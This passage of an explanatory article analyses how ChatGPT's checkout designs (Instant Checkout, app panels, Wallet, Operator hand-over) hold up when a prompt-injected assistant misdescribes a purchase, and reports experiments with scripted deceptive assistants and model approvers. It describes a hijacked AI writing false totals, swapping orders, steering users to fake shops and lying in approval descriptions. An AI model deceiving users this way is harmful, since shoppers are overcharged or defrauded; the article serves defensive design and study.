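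It is also unclear how thoroughly ChatGPT checks a merchant's arithmetic. OpenAI writes that each reply is for "display and validation", and it tests merchants' systems before launch. But some of its samples break its rules. One lists a 300-cent item with no discount and a subtotal of 0, and another gives a tax of "0.30" where the rules require a whole number of cents. These are presumably typing errors, but because of them the samples don't show whether ChatGPT would reject a session that doesn't add up. Bad arithmetic would have limited consequences for the user if the token's maximum is the total on the card, because the merchant couldn't charge more than that.

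### Independent analysis

No one appears to have published an independent audit of the Instant Checkout card. The account above relies on documents from OpenAI, Stripe and other companies with an interest in the protocol. Merchants have built working checkouts from these documents, which are good evidence of what the system is supposed to do but weaker evidence that nobody could get false text onto the card.

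The closest thing to an independent examination is a study of the protocol itself. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modelled four protocols, including OpenAI and Stripe's and Google's, in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that violate a security rule. If Tamarin finds one, it outputs it as a counterexample. If it proves the rule, no such sequence exists in the model, although the real software may differ from the model.

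The analysis makes assumptions that fit the problem of a hijacked shopping assistant well. It assumes that the assistant may not carry out what the user intended, and may choose the wrong service, alter details or repeat requests, whether because of prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. It also treats any detail that a protocol doesn't explicitly bind as unprotected.

Many of the rules they tested have this form:

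∀γ, i: Effect(γ) at time i ⇒ ∃j < i: Requirements(γ) at time j

Under this rule, an effect with details γ can happen only if its requirements were met earlier with the same details. For a kettle purchase, the effect could be a charge and the requirement could be the user's approval. If γ includes only the merchant, the session and the maximum amount, the token's limits are designed to make the rule hold. If γ also includes the items and the delivery address, the token alone cannot guarantee the rule, because it records neither.

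Jiang and colleagues examined 86 cases. In 46, they reproduced problems that were already known or included to calibrate the method, and the other 40 were new findings. These totals cover all four protocols, not just the one Instant Checkout uses. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with working demonstrations or similar evidence, and reported their results to the protocols' developers, who were still investigating or fixing several of the problems. They concluded that each step of a purchase can be valid by itself while the whole sequence departs from what the user authorised.

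A counterexample of this kind shows that a protocol permits a bad sequence, but not that ChatGPT can be made to carry it out, because OpenAI's software may well contain checks that the protocol doesn't mention. The analysis also covers only messages between computers, not what a user sees on the screen. To find out whether the card's title, seller and address are as hard to falsify as its total, someone would have to plant text in a product listing, buy through a real ChatGPT account, and compare the card with the merchant's record.

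## Who draws the checkout now that Instant Checkout has been scaled back?

OpenAI no longer expects most people who shop in ChatGPT to pay through Instant Checkout. In early March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling the feature back. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, checkout was moving into merchants' apps inside ChatGPT or back to merchants' websites. OpenAI confirmed the change on March 24.

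Few shops had ever used Instant Checkout. The Information counted a dozen live merchants on Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, while Shopify told Forrester the number was closer to 30. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* reports that OpenAI had to connect some merchants manually. ChatGPT also sometimes showed products that had sold out or that the merchant had never meant to sell there.

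Walmart ran the largest known trial of Instant Checkout. From November 2025 it offered about 200,000 products through the feature, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, later told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when people clicked through to Walmart's site, which presumably means it was about a third as high.

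The figure is weak evidence about the checkout card. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* describes a comparison between products sold in the chat and products that required a click to Walmart's site, so the two groups may have differed in price or popularity. A low conversion rate is also not necessarily bad for shoppers, since a user who sees $91.11 on an accurate card and refuses order B lowers it too. None of the reasons that OpenAI, Walmart or Forrester gave for the change involved false totals or prompt injection.

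### Where the purchases went

Shopify's merchants now sell through an in-app browser that opens their own online stores inside ChatGPT. Walmart built an app that runs in the chat, where customers can link their Walmart accounts, use the loyalty programme and pay through Walmart. OpenAI announced both in March. The cosmetics retailer Sephora was also launching an app and planned to add checkout later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*.

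Not every retailer moved away from selling in the chat. Axios reported in the same article that Gap was letting shoppers buy its clothes directly in Google's Gemini assistant and AI-powered search, through a new Google commerce protocol. Walmart was bringing its own shopping assistant, Sparky, to both Gemini and ChatGPT. Buying in Gemini can therefore involve quite different screens, depending on the shop. To judge any of these screens, we need to know whether the total comes from the retailer's server or from text that Gemini wrote.

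OpenAI also kept the name Instant Checkout after the original product ended. In July 2026, its developer documentation still used the name for the function that lets an app open ChatGPT's payment sheet. This may partly explain why Forrester reported that checkout inside ChatGPT was gone while OpenAI's documentation still offered it to approved partners.

### Three checkouts for ChatGPT apps

OpenAI gives app developers three ways to take payment. (It now calls the apps "plugins".) They apply only to physical goods for now.

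OpenAI recommends that most developers have users check out on the merchant's own site. The app shows products in the chat, and a "Buy now" button, if included, opens the merchant's checkout page. The merchant draws that page, calculates the total and charges the card. ChatGPT issues no payment token and sets no limit on the charge. A model compromised by prompt injection can still lead the user to the wrong product, but it doesn't draw the page where the user pays.

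An app can also let returning customers pay without leaving the chat. The customer picks a card already saved with the merchant, and the merchant's server charges it. The panel is not allowed to collect new card details. In this version the merchant's app draws the whole checkout, and OpenAI doesn't describe any token or spending limit that would prevent the merchant from charging more than the total shown on the panel.

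To accept a new card inside the chat, the app has to use ChatGPT's payment sheet, which was still in private beta in July 2026. The purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant's server prepares a checkout session with the items, the totals and the payment provider.
2. The app's panel displays the session so that the user can review it.
3. The user presses the panel's checkout button. The panel calls a function named requestCheckout and passes in the session.
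4. ChatGPT opens its own payment sheet, with the amount to charge and a choice of payment methods.
5. The user presses the pay button, and the merchant's server receives a token for the chosen method through a tool named complete_checkout.
6. The server takes the payment and returns the finished order.

The sheet looks much like the old card, but its figures come from a session that the app provides. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI requested the session directly from the merchant's server. Now OpenAI tells developers that they are responsible for constructing it. The app also supplies each item's name, description and picture, which the old session left out. ChatGPT adds the merchant's name and logo itself, so an app can't simply type in a more reputable shop's name.

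| Checkout | Who draws the final screen? | Who supplies the total? | What limits the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | ChatGPT | Merchant's server | Payment token, up to the total shown |
| Merchant's own site | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant's own software |
| App panel with saved cards | Merchant's app | Merchant's app | Merchant's own software |
| ChatGPT payment sheet | ChatGPT | Merchant's app | Payment token, probably up to the total shown |

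The last row includes "probably" because OpenAI gives an example of the token's limits but doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses the maximum. The example has the same kinds of limit as Instant Checkout's token. It appears in instructions for merchants that hold the card industry's top security certificate and want to receive the card number directly. For them the limit is closer to an instruction, since a merchant with the full card number can technically charge any amount.

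### How an app's panel gets its figures

In the table, "merchant's app" doesn't specify where the app got the number. It may have come from the merchant's server or from the model.

ChatGPT apps are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a chat assistant call tools on other companies' servers. MCP Apps extends the standard to interactive panels. Maintainers from both OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the proposal, which was announced in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification, *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), has been marked "stable" since January 26, 2026. A merchant can in principle build one panel and use it in several assistants.

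Three programs take part in the checkout. The host is the chat program, such as ChatGPT. The merchant's server supplies the tools and the code for the checkout panel. The panel runs in a sandboxed frame, an area of the chat window whose code can't reach the rest of the page. The model doesn't write the panel's code, so even a model compromised by prompt injection can't redesign it.

The model does write the tool call that makes the panel appear. It fills in the arguments, which are the values the tool asks for, such as a product identifier. The host then gives the panel these arguments and the server's result, in that order in the Model Context Protocol overview. In OpenAI's app kit, toolInput holds the arguments and toolOutput holds the structured data that the server returned.

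A panel therefore receives the model's version of the order before the server's. nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, a guide for developers, notes that the host can pass on the arguments piece by piece while the model is still writing them. A developer who wants the panel to appear quickly may draw it from the arguments and update it when the server's result arrives. If the code never replaces the total, the user sees a number that the model wrote.

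When a tool needs the user's approval before it runs, OpenAI withholds the arguments from the app's panel until the user approves the call. This prevents the panel from presenting the model's values as a settled order while the user is still deciding. It also leaves the panel empty during that time, so the user has to decide from whatever ChatGPT itself shows.

### Order B in two panels

Suppose a kettle shop has a ChatGPT app and a planted review has taken over the model. The model has chosen order B, the more expensive listing, and is trying to convince the user that it costs $50.78. The shop's developer could have designed the tool in two ways.

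A careful developer's tool accepts only an identifier and a quantity:

```
Model's arguments    item_id: kettle_b    quantity: 1
Server's result      item_id: kettle_b    quantity: 1    total: 9111
Panel shows          $91.11
```

As with Instant Checkout, the merchant's server works out the total and the model has nowhere to write a price.

Another developer notices that the model already knows the price from the search results and lets it pass the price along, which saves a lookup:

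```
Model's arguments    item_id: kettle_b    quantity: 1    total: 5078
Server's result      item_id: kettle_b    quantity: 1    status: ok
Panel shows          $50.78
```

The false total now appears in the shop's own typeface, beside a picture of a kettle and above a proper button. The shop's developer has added only a template, so in the notation of Irshad and colleagues the description still depends on m, the text that the model wrote, and not on the true parameters θ(a). A user can't tell the panels apart by looking, and would probably trust the second more than the same figure in a chat message.

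The total shown in the panel is reliable when the server has calculated it from its own price list. Telling developers to display the server's result isn't enough, because a server could accept the total of 5078 and copy it into its reply, and a panel that correctly reads toolOutput would still show $50.78.

Ordinary testing may not catch the mistake. OpenAI sensibly advises developers to test the payment sheet with realistic amounts, taxes and discounts, but a model working normally will copy the right total into its arguments. For order A, both panels correctly show $50.78. To find the difference, a tester would have to deliberately send the tool a false total and check whether it appears on the screen.

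### What happens after the user presses the button

The damage from a false panel depends on how the shop takes payment. If the button leads to the shop's own website, the user sees $91.11 on the checkout page and can still refuse.

If the button opens ChatGPT's payment sheet, the sheet shows whichever total the app passes to it. The server's total, $91.11, would contradict the panel. If the app passes the model's total instead, an official-looking sheet shows $50.78. But the token's limit probably comes from the same session, so the shop's attempt to collect $91.11 should fail, and the user would be misled without losing any money.

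With a saved card, there may be nothing to stop a wrong charge. The user sees $50.78 and confirms, but the shop's server looks up order B and charges the card $91.11. The shop isn't necessarily being dishonest, since its panel and its billing system took the total from different places.

The shop can fix this easily. When the user confirms, the panel can send the server the total that was on the screen, and the server can refuse to charge any other amount. Better still, the panel can fetch the order from the server before it draws the button, since MCP Apps lets a panel call the server's tools. That call passes through the host, but the model doesn't have to write it. Saved cards also have an advantage over new ones, because the customer has already bought from the merchant and may know how to reach it for a refund.

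Order C is harder to stop in all of these designs. If the tool accepts a product title from the model, the panel can show the genuine kettle's name next to the imitation's true total of $52.96. The amounts match everywhere, so neither a token limit nor a comparison of totals will block the payment. ChatGPT's payment sheet adds the merchant's name independently, but the beta is for marketplaces, so the name is presumably the marketplace's and not the seller's.

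There doesn't appear to be a published survey of how common panels of the second kind are. OpenAI's instructions steer developers away from such panels by calling for the server to return the session and for the totals to match the server's own calculations. Shops also have a strong interest in showing correct prices, because wrong ones lead to complaints and disputed charges. The error seems more likely in apps that don't sell anything themselves, such as a price comparison tool or a budget planner, where the model gathers figures from several sites and the app only displays them.

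### Panels that the model puts together

In MCP Apps, a developer designs the panel in advance. A chat program can instead let the model assemble one from ready-made parts, such as headings, price rows, pictures and buttons. The model writes a short description of the parts and their contents, and the platform's software draws the panel. This lets the model produce a suitable screen for a request no developer planned for.

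Letting the model fill in a checkout removes most of the benefit of having software draw the screen. The platform controls how a price row looks, but the model chooses the price. A model compromised by prompt injection could request a heading that reads "Steel kettle", a row that reads "Total: $50.78" and a button labelled "Pay" that places order B. It could also leave out the seller's name or move the delivery charge into small print. All four false accounts of the kettle in the earlier discussion of model-written summaries would work just as well here.

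A partial remedy is to have the model point to a value instead of writing it. The model would ask for a row that displays "the total of this checkout session", and the software would fill in $91.11 from the merchant's record. The model could no longer invent the figure, but it could still omit the row, point to the session for a different order, or add a line underneath promising a $40.33 refund after payment.

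A platform could go further by providing a single checkout component that always shows the whole session and that the model can place in the chat but not edit. This would largely recreate Instant Checkout's card. The platform would also have to stop the model from assembling a convincing copy out of ordinary components, because most users won't know which panels the model can write. Irshad and colleagues drew their confirmation in the browser's own frame for a similar reason. A payment sheet that opens over the chat, outside the area where the model's panels appear, gives some of the same protection.

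### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's newest way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, brings back a confirmation screen outside the merchant's app. It works through dots, personal agents that carry out tasks for the user. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card* describes OpenAI's demonstration, in which the agent finds something suitable and reports back, and a payment screen then appears for approval. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*, the screen shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card.

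OpenAI's software evidently draws this screen, but the published accounts don't make clear where its figures come from. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the substitute card numbers work with merchants' existing checkouts, so a shop may not have to send OpenAI a checkout session at all. In that case, the total has to come from the web page. If ordinary software reads it there, the figure is as reliable as the shop. If the agent's model reads it and writes it into a payment request, a prompt-injected model can put $50.78 on the screen while the cart holds order B. Businesses can also offer tools that let agents manage a cart, which would give OpenAI a better source for the total.

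Face ID confirms that the right person approved the screen, but it doesn't check what the screen showed.

The substitute card number could provide the missing protection if it worked only for the approved amount at the approved shop, as OpenAI promised for Instant Checkout's tokens. The reports on Wallet mention a separate card number, security code and expiry date, but no maximum charge. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* described Visa's part of the system as card credentials bound to a specific agent. That should stop a thief who copies the number, but not a prompt-injected model, which is already inside the agent allowed to use it.

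The limit matters because the user approves the payment before the agent has finished buying. OpenAI warned users that approving a payment doesn't mean the shop has received an order, and that they should check the retailer's confirmation. Between the approval and the order, an agent with a card number without that limit could change the cart.

According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The record can't prevent a false total, but it could help the user afterwards. Someone charged $91.11 would have a record of approving $50.78, and someone who received an imitation would have a record naming the genuine kettle.

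OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time. Users would then not see a screen for each order. With a $60 limit on kettles, the payment card would decline order B at $91.11 and pay for order C at $52.96.

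## Is it safer to hand payment over to the user, as Operator did?

When Operator handed payment over, the user saw the shop's own page, with a total the model couldn't rewrite. But by then the model had already chosen the shop, filled the cart and perhaps typed in the delivery address.

### Takeover mode, step by step

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers. Willison described it at launch as a copy of Chrome that OpenAI hosted in the cloud and that users reached through a website. In takeover mode, the kettle purchase would have gone roughly like this:

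1. The user asks for one kettle under $60 delivered. Operator opens a shop in the remote browser, puts a kettle in the cart and goes to the checkout.
2. The shop asks for a login or a card number. Operator stops and asks the user to take control.
3. The user operates the same remote browser with their own mouse and keyboard, and enters the details.
4. The user either presses the shop's order button or leaves it for Operator.
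5. The user hands control back, and Operator carries on from there.

OpenAI also trained Operator to hand control to the user when a site showed a CAPTCHA, and users could take control at any time. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a published copy of the product's instructions, told the model not to ask for payment methods "unless absolutely necessary", and to have the user enter them in takeover mode.

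The fourth step matters a lot for safety, and OpenAI left it open. In the launch demonstration that Willison watched, OpenAI's team took control to enter the card details and also made the final purchase. But the instructions required the user only to enter the details. A user could type the card number, hand back control and let Operator place the order after a written confirmation.

OpenAI says that Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered, so the model should not have been able to see it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for Operator's first successor, makes the same promise about screenshots. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes OpenAI as saying that it didn't store the data either. These are OpenAI's statements about its own software, and users have no easy way to check them.

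The model could see the page again as soon as the user handed back control, so its next screenshot would have included whatever the shop still displayed, possibly the user's address and the last digits of the card. The browser also kept its cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor, so the user could remain signed in to the shop during the next task.

Turning off the screenshots probably turned off a safeguard too. OpenAI explained in its May 2025 update that Operator's prompt injection monitor examined the current screenshot. Without screenshots, the monitor presumably had nothing to examine, so only the user was checking the page.

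### Watch mode

On some sites, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI called this watch mode. OpenAI's published example shows a notice with a request that the user monitor mail.google.com, a warning that the site handles sensitive data, and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

OpenAI gave email and financial services as examples of sites that needed watching. It didn't mention shops, so the kettle purchase probably wouldn't have triggered watch mode. If it had, an attentive user might have seen Operator add the $79.00 kettle to the cart.

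Software can tell that a user has stopped moving the mouse, but not whether they are reading. In its injection tests, OpenAI noted that watch mode covered the one attack that still worried it. But the user would have had to be there, and even then could have missed a single wrong click among dozens of ordinary ones.

### Orders A, B and C on the shop's own page

If the shop is genuine and the user takes over at the checkout, the page shows $50.78 for order A and $91.11 for order B. It shows $91.11 even if a prompt injection has just made Operator write in the chat that the kettle costs $50.78. The model could click and type on the shop's page, but the total came from the shop's server. The page would also list the $8 cleaning kit, which a model-written summary could leave out.

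Handing over payment works only if the user checks the order. Someone who takes over to type in a payment card number is focused on a narrower task than someone approving an order on a checkout card. Many shops also spread the checkout over several pages or collapse the order summary on small screens, so the final total may not be next to the box for the card number. ChatGPT's checkout card put the order and the pay button on the same screen for every merchant, whereas after a hand-over the layout depends on the shop.

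The shop's page would show a total of $52.96 for Order C, with whatever name and picture the seller of the imitation chose. Here the hand-over has a modest advantage over a card, because the user is on a full website and can open the product page, read the reviews and check the returns policy before paying. But they still have to suspect something first, and a total under $60 gives them no reason to be suspicious.

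The delivery address is easier to miss. If the model had typed in a stranger's address, the correct kettle could be sent there at about the expected price. Most shops show the address before payment, but perhaps on the page before the user takes over.

Who presses the order button also matters. If the user presses it, the shop has the order and the model can no longer change what the user just agreed to. If the user only enters the card number, an injected model can swap order A for order B after getting control back, and the shop will charge the card $91.11. Keeping the card details from the model doesn't prevent this, because the shop already has them and there is no equivalent of Instant Checkout's payment token to block the charge.

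Operator may also not hand payment over to the user at all. If a shop has saved the user's card and the remote browser is still signed in, buying the second kettle may require neither a login nor a card number. The user then sees only Operator's written question. Some shops ask for the card's security code every time, which would bring the user back to the page, but many don't. The protection is therefore strongest on a first purchase from a shop and can disappear as saved cards and logins make the assistant more convenient.

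### Is the page really the shop?

The total on the merchant's page is reliable only if the page belongs to an honest merchant. An attacker's page can show anything.

A prompt-injected model could therefore take the user to a copy of a well-known shop that shows the right kettle, the right seller and a price of $50.78. Once the user takes control and types in the card number, the attacker can try to charge any amount or use the number elsewhere. This could happen even if takeover mode works as OpenAI described and the model never sees the card.

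In the talk *Operating Operator*, security researcher Kokatsu (2025) reported that a hostile site could leave a user unable to tell a fake page in Operator's remote browser from the real one.

People already fall for fake shops without a chat assistant, but a remote browser makes the fakes harder to spot. Users didn't type the address or choose the link, they arrive in the middle of a checkout they didn't start, and they may be looking at it in a small window on a phone. They also lose a warning from their password manager, which normally offers a saved password only on the site it belongs to, so a missing offer can be a clue that the site is a copy. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the remote browser that ChatGPT uses today has none of the saved passwords or extensions from the user's own browser.

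OpenAI has since added a partial remedy for logins. Before ChatGPT shows a sign-in request, a second model checks the request and the information's destination for signs of phishing. The user can see the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live site before continuing. This is better than asking people to judge a page unaided, because it directs them to the address just before they sign in. The second model can also be fooled, though its task is much narrower than shopping. OpenAI describes this check only for usernames and passwords, not for card numbers that users type after taking over the browser.

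The card issuer may decline a suspicious charge, and the user can dispute one, so a fake shop won't necessarily cost the user money. But these protections apply to any card payment, and they come after the mistake.

The table compares the hand-over with Instant Checkout's card. It assumes that the user reads whatever is on the screen.

| What goes wrong | Hand-over to the merchant's page | Platform-drawn card |
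|---|---|---|
| The model picks order B at a genuine shop | The page shows $91.11 | The card shows $91.11 |
| The model picks order C on a marketplace | The page shows $52.96, with more detail about the seller | The card shows $52.96, with less detail |
| The model types in the wrong address | Depends on the shop's checkout | The user confirms the shipping details |
| The model changes the order after the user agrees | Possible if the user hands back control before the order goes in | The token limits the total and the merchant |
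| The model chooses a fake shop | The page can show anything, and the attacker gets the card number | OpenAI has to approve the merchant first |

At an honest shop, a hand-over protects the total from a prompt-injected model about as well as a platform-drawn card does. The card is clearly stronger against fake shops and late changes. The hand-over's main advantage is that merchants don't have to join anything, and few ever joined Instant Checkout. The hand-over is also much better than a model-written summary, as long as the user places the order personally.

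### What replaced Operator

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator and its takeover mode, is also gone. Its help page sends users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on July 9, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). Work is for paying subscribers and has two versions, one that runs in the cloud and one that runs on the user's computer.

ChatGPT's cloud browser at first did not handle payments. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials and stopped if a site required a login or payment. ChatGPT could then give the user the page to review.

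This was probably the safest hand-over OpenAI has offered. A user who opened the shop's page in their own browser would have had their own password manager and bookmarks, and would most likely have had to fill the cart again, because the remote browser's cart would not normally carry over. An injected model could still have recommended the wrong kettle, but it could not have added a cleaning kit to the cart or changed the address. The hand-over was also rather tedious, and it lasted less than two months.

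Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added the sign-in form on August 25. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

That changes what the user looks at. In the kettle purchase, the login may come before the cart has anything in it, so the user checks a sign-in page and never needs to see the total. If the shop has a saved card, the next step is the payment itself. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation "in chat" before a payment, but not whether the model writes the request or software fills it in from the page. If the model writes it, a user with a saved card again relies on a model-written summary, much like Operator's, and can approve order B believing it is order A.

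The user can still take over from ChatGPT, which asks for this if it gets stuck and provides a link on request. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, tried it the day after the sign-in form appeared. On his Mac, the feature didn't work in Safari. In other cases, ChatGPT asked him to take over but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. On his iPhone, he successfully took over to solve a CAPTCHA, and the sites he had signed in to there stayed signed in when he went back to his Mac. He was testing logins, not purchases, and the product may well have improved since. But people will avoid a takeover that freezes, which would benefit an attacker.

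The cloud browser also keeps working after the user closes the app, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI's help page for it doesn't mention watch mode. Operator required the user to be present on sensitive sites, whereas the newer browser determines when to interrupt the user. A user who is away is less likely to notice a prompt-injected model tampering with the cart than one who is watching.

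On the user's own computer, ChatGPT has a browser inside the desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the user signs in there when prompted and can follow the page as ChatGPT works. ChatGPT may suggest using Chrome instead, through an extension that can use the user's signed-in sessions. That saves time, but it gives the agent access to shops where the user already has accounts and probably saved cards.

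OpenAI's *Customer responsibilities in safeguarding financial data* tells users not to put card numbers, security codes or PINs into a conversation, a rule that has stayed the same throughout. A request from the assistant to type a card number into the chat is therefore a clear warning sign, whatever the stated reason.

### Paying without visiting the shop's page

ChatGPT Wallet reverses the hand-over. The agent finishes the purchase on the shop's site, while the user approves a payment screen in ChatGPT. OpenAI intends it for dots and for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding tool.

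The wallet protects users from a fake shop better than a hand-over does, because the shop never receives the real card number. According to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, the substitute number works only once. That would stop an attacker from charging it again, although a single charge can still be too large if the number has no maximum. Business Today reports that users can already set spending limits, but Hindustan Times lists these as a future feature.

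The wallet, however, gives up the main strength of the hand-over, which is that a user who pays on a genuine shop's page reads the total the shop will charge. A wallet user instead reads a figure on OpenAI's screen, and OpenAI hasn't made its source clear. A cautious user could check the price on the shop's page in a separate browser before approving, but that takes about as long as the hand-over did.

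Rivals seem to be adopting a similar approval step. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) likens the wallet's security check to the one in Meta's Muse. Google's Gemini agent also asks for confirmation before high-impact actions. In each case the user approves a request from the assistant's own company, and the shop's page is no longer part of the process.

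Some companies, including Delta, United and Amazon, ban agents from buying, according to Engadget. Others may block agents by accident. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has asked websites to recognise signed requests from its agents and to work with their payment providers to identify legitimate purchases. Where an agent can't buy, it can still recommend a product, and the user pays in their own browser.

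## What happened when the two kinds of confirmation were tested?

In autumn 2026, two research teams tested software-drawn cards against weaker confirmations. In both experiments, the weaker confirmation let more than half of the attacks through, while the card let through almost none as long as the approver relied on it. Each team had designed the card it tested and published its results as a preprint, before peer review. The approvers were short programs or language models, not people, and no real money moved. Neither team tested ChatGPT's checkout.

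*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) made the comparison that matters more for a chat assistant, because its weaker confirmation was a description the assistant wrote itself. Irshad and colleagues' formal argument predicts that such descriptions will fail, but they compared their card with a confirmation that repeated the text on a web page's button.

### How the test of written descriptions worked

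Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program on a separate computer that receives every tool call the assistant makes. If a call needs approval, the gateway holds it, draws a card from the call's contents and shows the card to the approver. If the approver says yes, the gateway carries out the stored call, whatever the assistant sends next. The assistant can add an explanation, which appears on the card in a box marked as untrusted. The gateway could also show a description written by the assistant instead of the card. Nothing else changed between the two versions, so any difference in results comes from the source of the text.

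The tasks came from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which an assistant handles office work, travel, banking and Slack messages and encounters planted instructions. The team paired tasks with attacks to get 609 combinations. A script played the assistant instead of a language model. It replayed the correct steps of the user's task, inserted the attacker's action, and described it as the action the user was waiting for. In the kettle purchase, this would mean requesting order B, the $91.11 listing, while describing order A at $50.78.

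The experiment begins after the attacker has taken over the assistant. Its figures estimate how often a dishonest assistant gets its action past the approver, not how often prompt injection works.

The researchers scripted several approvers. One compared what was on the screen with the action the task called for and never missed a difference. Another believed the assistant's words whenever they were visible. The table shows the share of the 609 attacks that succeeded.

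| What the approver saw | Approver who compares it with the task | Approver who trusts the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Description written by the assistant | 54% | 54% |
| Full card, with the assistant's explanation in a box | 3% | 54% |
| Full card, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

For the careful approver, the card cut the attack success rate from 54% to 3%. The 609 combinations draw on only 26 different attacks, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 42% to 65% and 0% to 11%. The attacks that still succeeded all involved actions for which the gateway never asked for approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, which are the closest to shopping, the card cut the success rate from 67% to zero.

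An assistant that lied in its own description still failed almost half the time, probably because it did not always have an expected request to imitate. When the researchers ran the tasks without attacks, the gateway asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average, so at least a quarter of the tasks involved no approval, and an unexpected request would have stood out. A purchase always ends in a payment, so the attack's success rate for shopping would presumably be higher than 54%. In a separate set of scripted scenarios, one attack always had an expected email to imitate. It succeeded every time against the written description and 10% of the time against the card, even though the approver shown the card sometimes overlooked differences.

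### When the approver believes the assistant

The card did not protect the approver who trusted the assistant's words. The screen showed both the correct details and the false explanation, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time, the same as without the card. Showing the card without the explanation cut this to 5%.

This result should worry designers of chat checkouts the most. OpenAI could easily keep the model's words off the checkout card, but keeping them off the screen was harder because the card appeared in a conversation where the model had just described the kettle. A user who reads "$50.78 with delivery and tax" in the chat and treats the card as a formality behaves like the trusting script. A payment sheet that opens over the chat might help by covering some of the conversation, although the user has already read it.

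The two scripts are extremes, and real shoppers presumably fall somewhere between them. The experiment can't show where in that range they are, and for the full card it runs from 3% to 54%.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some products already let a model approve an assistant's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models from nine companies in that role. Each model received the user's request and one approval request at a time, with instructions to approve only what the user had asked for. There were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, some of which looked slightly suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for. The models saw each one in three forms: the assistant's description, the card with the assistant's explanation, and the card alone. They made 6,120 decisions, at a total cost of $8.48.

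The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the assistant's description and 98% when they saw the card. Every model improved. The weakest went from 13% to 90%, and the one that did best with descriptions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, went from 52% to 100%. In one attack, the user asked for a report to go to their boss and the assistant secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved this action when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model justified its approval by writing, "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the action as described.

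The 30% catch rate depends on the mix of attacks. When the models had only the assistant's account, they caught none of the false descriptions, hidden extra recipients or instructions pushed out of view. They caught 96% of the look-alike web addresses, because the account repeated the suspicious address. Without the three look-alike attacks, the overall rate would have been about 20%. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart.

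The card did worst, at 88%, against attacks that replaced one visible value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. Some models accepted the wrong value even though the card accurately displayed it. Of the attacks tested, these are the closest to order C, the $52.96 imitation kettle, where everything on the card is accurate and nothing looks wrong.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had filled message bodies with text such as "<report placeholder>" to avoid using real content. The card showed this text and the assistant's description didn't, so models objected that the assistant was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Models gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, and without those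 88 the rate falls to 2%.

The same accident could have inflated the 98%, since a model might refuse an attack because of the placeholder rather than the attack itself. Kodathala and colleagues checked this by counting every refusal that mentioned the placeholder as a miss, and the card still caught 92%.

A checkout card that showed raw data could cause similar trouble. "Item kettle_a, quantity 1" is accurate, but a shopper might well hesitate over it and go back to the friendlier description in the chat.

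Removing the assistant's explanation from the card affected the models much less than it affected the trusting script, changing at most two of 34 decisions for any model. But unlike shoppers, the models had a written instruction to compare the action with the request, and nothing else to do.

A model can also be a poor approver if it reads the seller's text. *Beyond the Mandate* describes an attack on Google's payment protocol in which a user asks for one camera for no more than $50 and leaves the assistant to buy it later. A second model is supposed to compare the proposed payment limits with the request, but it accepts the merchant's terms as justification for a higher limit and gives no warning. The user signs, and the merchant charges $80. The paper proposes using ordinary software to show the exact maximum and reject anything above the user's limit. That would stop order B without relying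 on anybody's judgement.

### Cards that show too little, or repeat the wrong thing

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank's approval screen might. For this comparison, the assistant described its actions honestly, and the approver was a script that read only the prominent fields and missed some differences. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card left out an email's subject, its text and any extra recipients, so the approver couldn't object to them.

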